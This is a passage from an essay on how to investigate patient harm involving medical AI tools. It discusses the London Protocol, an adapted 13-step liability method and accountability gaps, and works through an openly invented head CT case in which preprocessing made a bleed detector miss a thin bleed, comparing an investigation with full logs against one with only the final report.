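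*From Blame to Learning* summarises the method. Investigators look first for problems in the management of care (the protocol uses this term instead of "error"), and then for contributing factors at eight levels: the patient, the individual staff member, the task, the team, the work environment, the information systems, the organisation and the wider institutional context. The current edition gives patients and families a larger role and covers a longer period, including the support people need afterwards. In the case of the woman with the missed bleed, an investigator might find an exhausted doctor, a screen that displayed "0.98" without explanation, and a hospital that had never tested the tool on its own patients.

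The eight levels are useful mainly because they make it harder for investigators to stop too early. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* reports that hospital analyses commonly stop at human error without identifying what led to it. An AI investigation could just as easily conclude that the algorithm was wrong without identifying why.

Johnston and colleagues would keep the patient's journey at the centre of the protocol and reconstruct how the technology, the staff and the clinical environment performed together. They point out that investigators can normally reconstruct a clinician's decisions from the available evidence without knowing her complete thought process. They argue that an inquiry involving AI likewise needs enough evidence to explain the harm, but not every computation inside the model. Medical AI may therefore require new duties to log, retain and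 share evidence, but not a separate kind of investigation.

This is a sensible standard, although their short letter doesn't apply it to a case or define how much evidence is enough. The amount needed depends on the purpose of the investigation. An investigator doesn't need to examine the network's weights to find out whether the detector's result reached the doctor before the discharge. But the hospital needs to know what kind of scan the detector fails on before deciding whether to switch it off for other patients, and finding that out may take a great deal of technical work.

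### A forensic method in thirteen steps

*Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Cecchi, Calabrò and colleagues, 2025) adapts a 13-step European guideline for assessing medical liability. The adapted version combines a check of the risks before harm occurs with an analysis of the causes afterwards.

The first two steps are to examine the training data and the model's scientific basis before anyone uses the model. If an output later proves wrong, investigators identify the error, work out the correct output and ask whether they can reconstruct how the model reached its answer. They then check the input. If it was sound, they retest the model's performance and classify the error as an input error, a structural error in the model or an exceptional case. The remaining steps are to consider whether the error was justifiable given what people knew at the time, test the causal links with counterfactual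 questions, estimate the damage and recommend improvements.

In one example, a triage tool gives low priority to a patient with chest pain, who then sees a doctor late and has a heart attack. Investigators would check whether the training data included enough women and older adults, who may have unusual symptoms, and whether staff entered the vital signs correctly. If the model is a black box, they would test it with chosen inputs, including some close to the patient's original data, as DeGrave's group did with X-rays.

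Cecchi and colleagues class an error as an "exceptional case" if the model still performs as well as it did in development and still conforms to good scientific practice. But a detector that always missed thin bleeds would perform just as it did in development if its developers had tested it on few such bleeds. Its misses would then be classed as exceptional even though they were consistent. Retesting the model on patients like the injured one, as well as on a general sample, would reduce this risk.

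The adaptation also replaces the original steps about the doctor's conduct with steps about the model. Both matter in the head CT case, so investigators would have to use both versions. Cecchi and colleagues have not yet validated the method on real cases. It currently consists of prompts and questions for a language model, whose output investigators would also have to check and log.

### Who answers for the harm

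If an inquiry finds eight levels of contributing factors, each party can blame the others. The patient's family may learn that staffing, software, training and national policy all played a part, and that nobody will lose a job or pay for her care. Responsibility for medical AI is often unclear even before an injury. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which nobody has clearly assigned duties such as validating, monitoring and correcting a system, or nobody consistently carries them out.

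Defenders of system-wide inquiries reply that finding causes and assigning blame are separate jobs. The London Protocol keeps its analysis separate from disciplinary procedures, which encourages staff to admit what went wrong, but it leaves those procedures in place. Johnston and colleagues say only that reconstruction should come before anyone assigns responsibility. Macrae also wants clear accountability for improvements, so a good report would state that the manufacturer must correct the software by a certain date and that the hospital must check the correction.

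The reply is convincing only if a second process exists and can obtain the facts. A confidential inquiry could keep those facts from the family, just as a confidential transcript audit could. A reasonable compromise would be to protect what staff say in interviews but make the scan, the log and the model version available to both processes. Confidentiality is meant to encourage staff to speak truthfully, and the accuracy of these records doesn't depend on it.

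### The head CT case with a full log

Suppose the woman's hospital used MedLog and also kept the processed scan and a record of what appeared on the screen. The findings below are invented, like the case.

On the day she returns, a safety officer stops the deletion of her records and copies the log, the original and processed scans, and the chart's access log. The officer also asks the manufacturer to keep the version of the detector that ran that night. The copied scans match the references in the log, so they are the files the log describes.

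The detector produced its result at 02:14. The access log shows that the doctor opened the result at 02:16 and signed the discharge at 02:31. The two systems have separate clocks, so the investigator compares the times they recorded for the scan's arrival and finds a gap of 40 seconds, which is too small to change the order of events. The log is strong evidence that the doctor read the result, but it does not prove it.

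The log lists the detector as version 3.1, but the hospital now runs version 3.3. The manufacturer supplies the old version voluntarily; otherwise, a court might have had to order it to. The old version's hash matches the one recorded at installation, which confirms the weights and the threshold. However, the manufacturer has lost the old program that removed the skull from the image and can supply only a newer one.

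The investigator runs version 3.1 on the processed scan ten times and gets a *z* of 3.9 each time, which shows that "no bleed, 0.98" was the model's real output for that input. The investigator then removes the skull from the original scan with the newer program and runs version 3.1 again. This time *z* is −0.5, which the screen would display as "bleed, 0.62". The detector was the same in both runs, so the difference must come from how the image was prepared. Someone who saw only the second result might accuse the hospital of falsifying the log.

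A radiologist who doesn't know the outcome rereads the original scan among 20 others and reports a thin layer of blood under the skull. The old processed image is missing a strip at that spot. The investigator changes one thing at a time in the processed image and runs version 3.1 again after each change.

| Change to the processed scan | *z* | Display |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | No bleed, 0.98 |
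| Missing strip with blood restored | −0.6 | Bleed, 0.65 |
| Equal strip without blood restored on the other side | 3.8 | No bleed, 0.98 |
| Brightness adjusted to match another scanner | 3.1 | No bleed, 0.96 |

Restoring the strip reverses the network's answer for this scan, but restoring an arbitrary strip does not. It remains unknown what the network responded to within the strip, but the investigator does not need to know this, because the program that cut the strip away caused the error. In Cecchi's scheme, this is an input error on the technical side, caused by the design of the platform and not by the staff who used it.

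To see whether other patients are at risk, the officer finds 80 scans from the past year on which doctors later confirmed a thin bleed next to the skull. The detector had missed 24 of them, or 30% (95% interval 21–41%), although its instructions stated a miss rate of no more than 10%. With the newer preparation program, version 3.1 misses 9. This establishes the weakness on these scans, but the true miss rate can only be inferred, because the 80 don't include patients whose bleeds nobody discovered. Rereading a random sample of "no bleed" scans would help to estimate how many such bleeds there were.

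The investigator interviews the doctor before telling her any of this. The doctor says she found the result reassuring and that the woman seemed well. Her earlier cases in the log support this. She sent home 41 of 43 comparable patients with a "no bleed" result, but asked a radiologist to read the scans of all 11 whose results showed a bleed. So she would probably have asked a radiologist to read this woman's scan if the screen had displayed a warning.

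The last link is medical. Suppose experts estimate a 90% chance that a warning would have kept the woman in hospital, and a 70% chance that treatment there would have prevented her injury. These estimates are inferences, however good the log is. Together they give a 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% chance that a correct result would have prevented the injury. If the first figure were also 70%, the combined chance would be 49%, even though each link is likely on its own. A court may decide each link separately, but a safety report should give the combined uncertainty.

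### The same case with only the final report

Now suppose the hospital has only the final scan report from the first visit. It reads "No intracranial bleed. AI result reviewed" and has a signature time of 02:29.

| Step | What the investigator can still do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Copy the report; ask whether the manufacturer stored anything | Report established; scan and output lost |
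| Fix the timeline | Compare the signature time with the family's memory | Signature time established; order of events inferred |
| Retrieve the version | Search invoices and update notices | Inferred to be 3.1 or 3.2 |
| Re-run the model | Nothing, without the scan | Lost |
| Change one input at a time | Test the tool on other patients' scans | General weakness may be established; effect on her scan lost |
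| Check similar patients | Use published studies and the manufacturer's tests | Performance elsewhere established; performance here inferred |
| Reconstruct the doctor's decision | Interview her | What she saw and would have done inferred from memory |

Running the detector on the woman's second scan, which the hospital still has, would not show how it handled the thin layer of blood two days earlier. By the second scan, the blood was pressing on her brain, so the detector would probably report a bleed with high confidence.

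The report's "AI result reviewed" would be true whether the software found no bleed and the doctor agreed, or it flagged a bleed and she dismissed the warning. Mock jurors judged a radiologist much more harshly in the second situation, but the investigator can't tell which happened without relying on the doctor's word.

Keeping the original scan would let investigators recover part of what was lost. *Kenneth Edwards*, a coroner's report published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, concerns a death in March 2025 and doesn't mention AI. After Edwards died, a review of his first CT scan found a thin layer of blood that had been missed when the scan was first reported. A similar review could show that the woman's bleed was visible on the night she went home.

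But the scan alone could also mislead the investigator about the software. If the investigator prepared the scan with the newer program, the detector would output "bleed, 0.62". Without a record of the original output, the investigator might reasonably conclude that the detector had warned the doctor and that she had ignored it.
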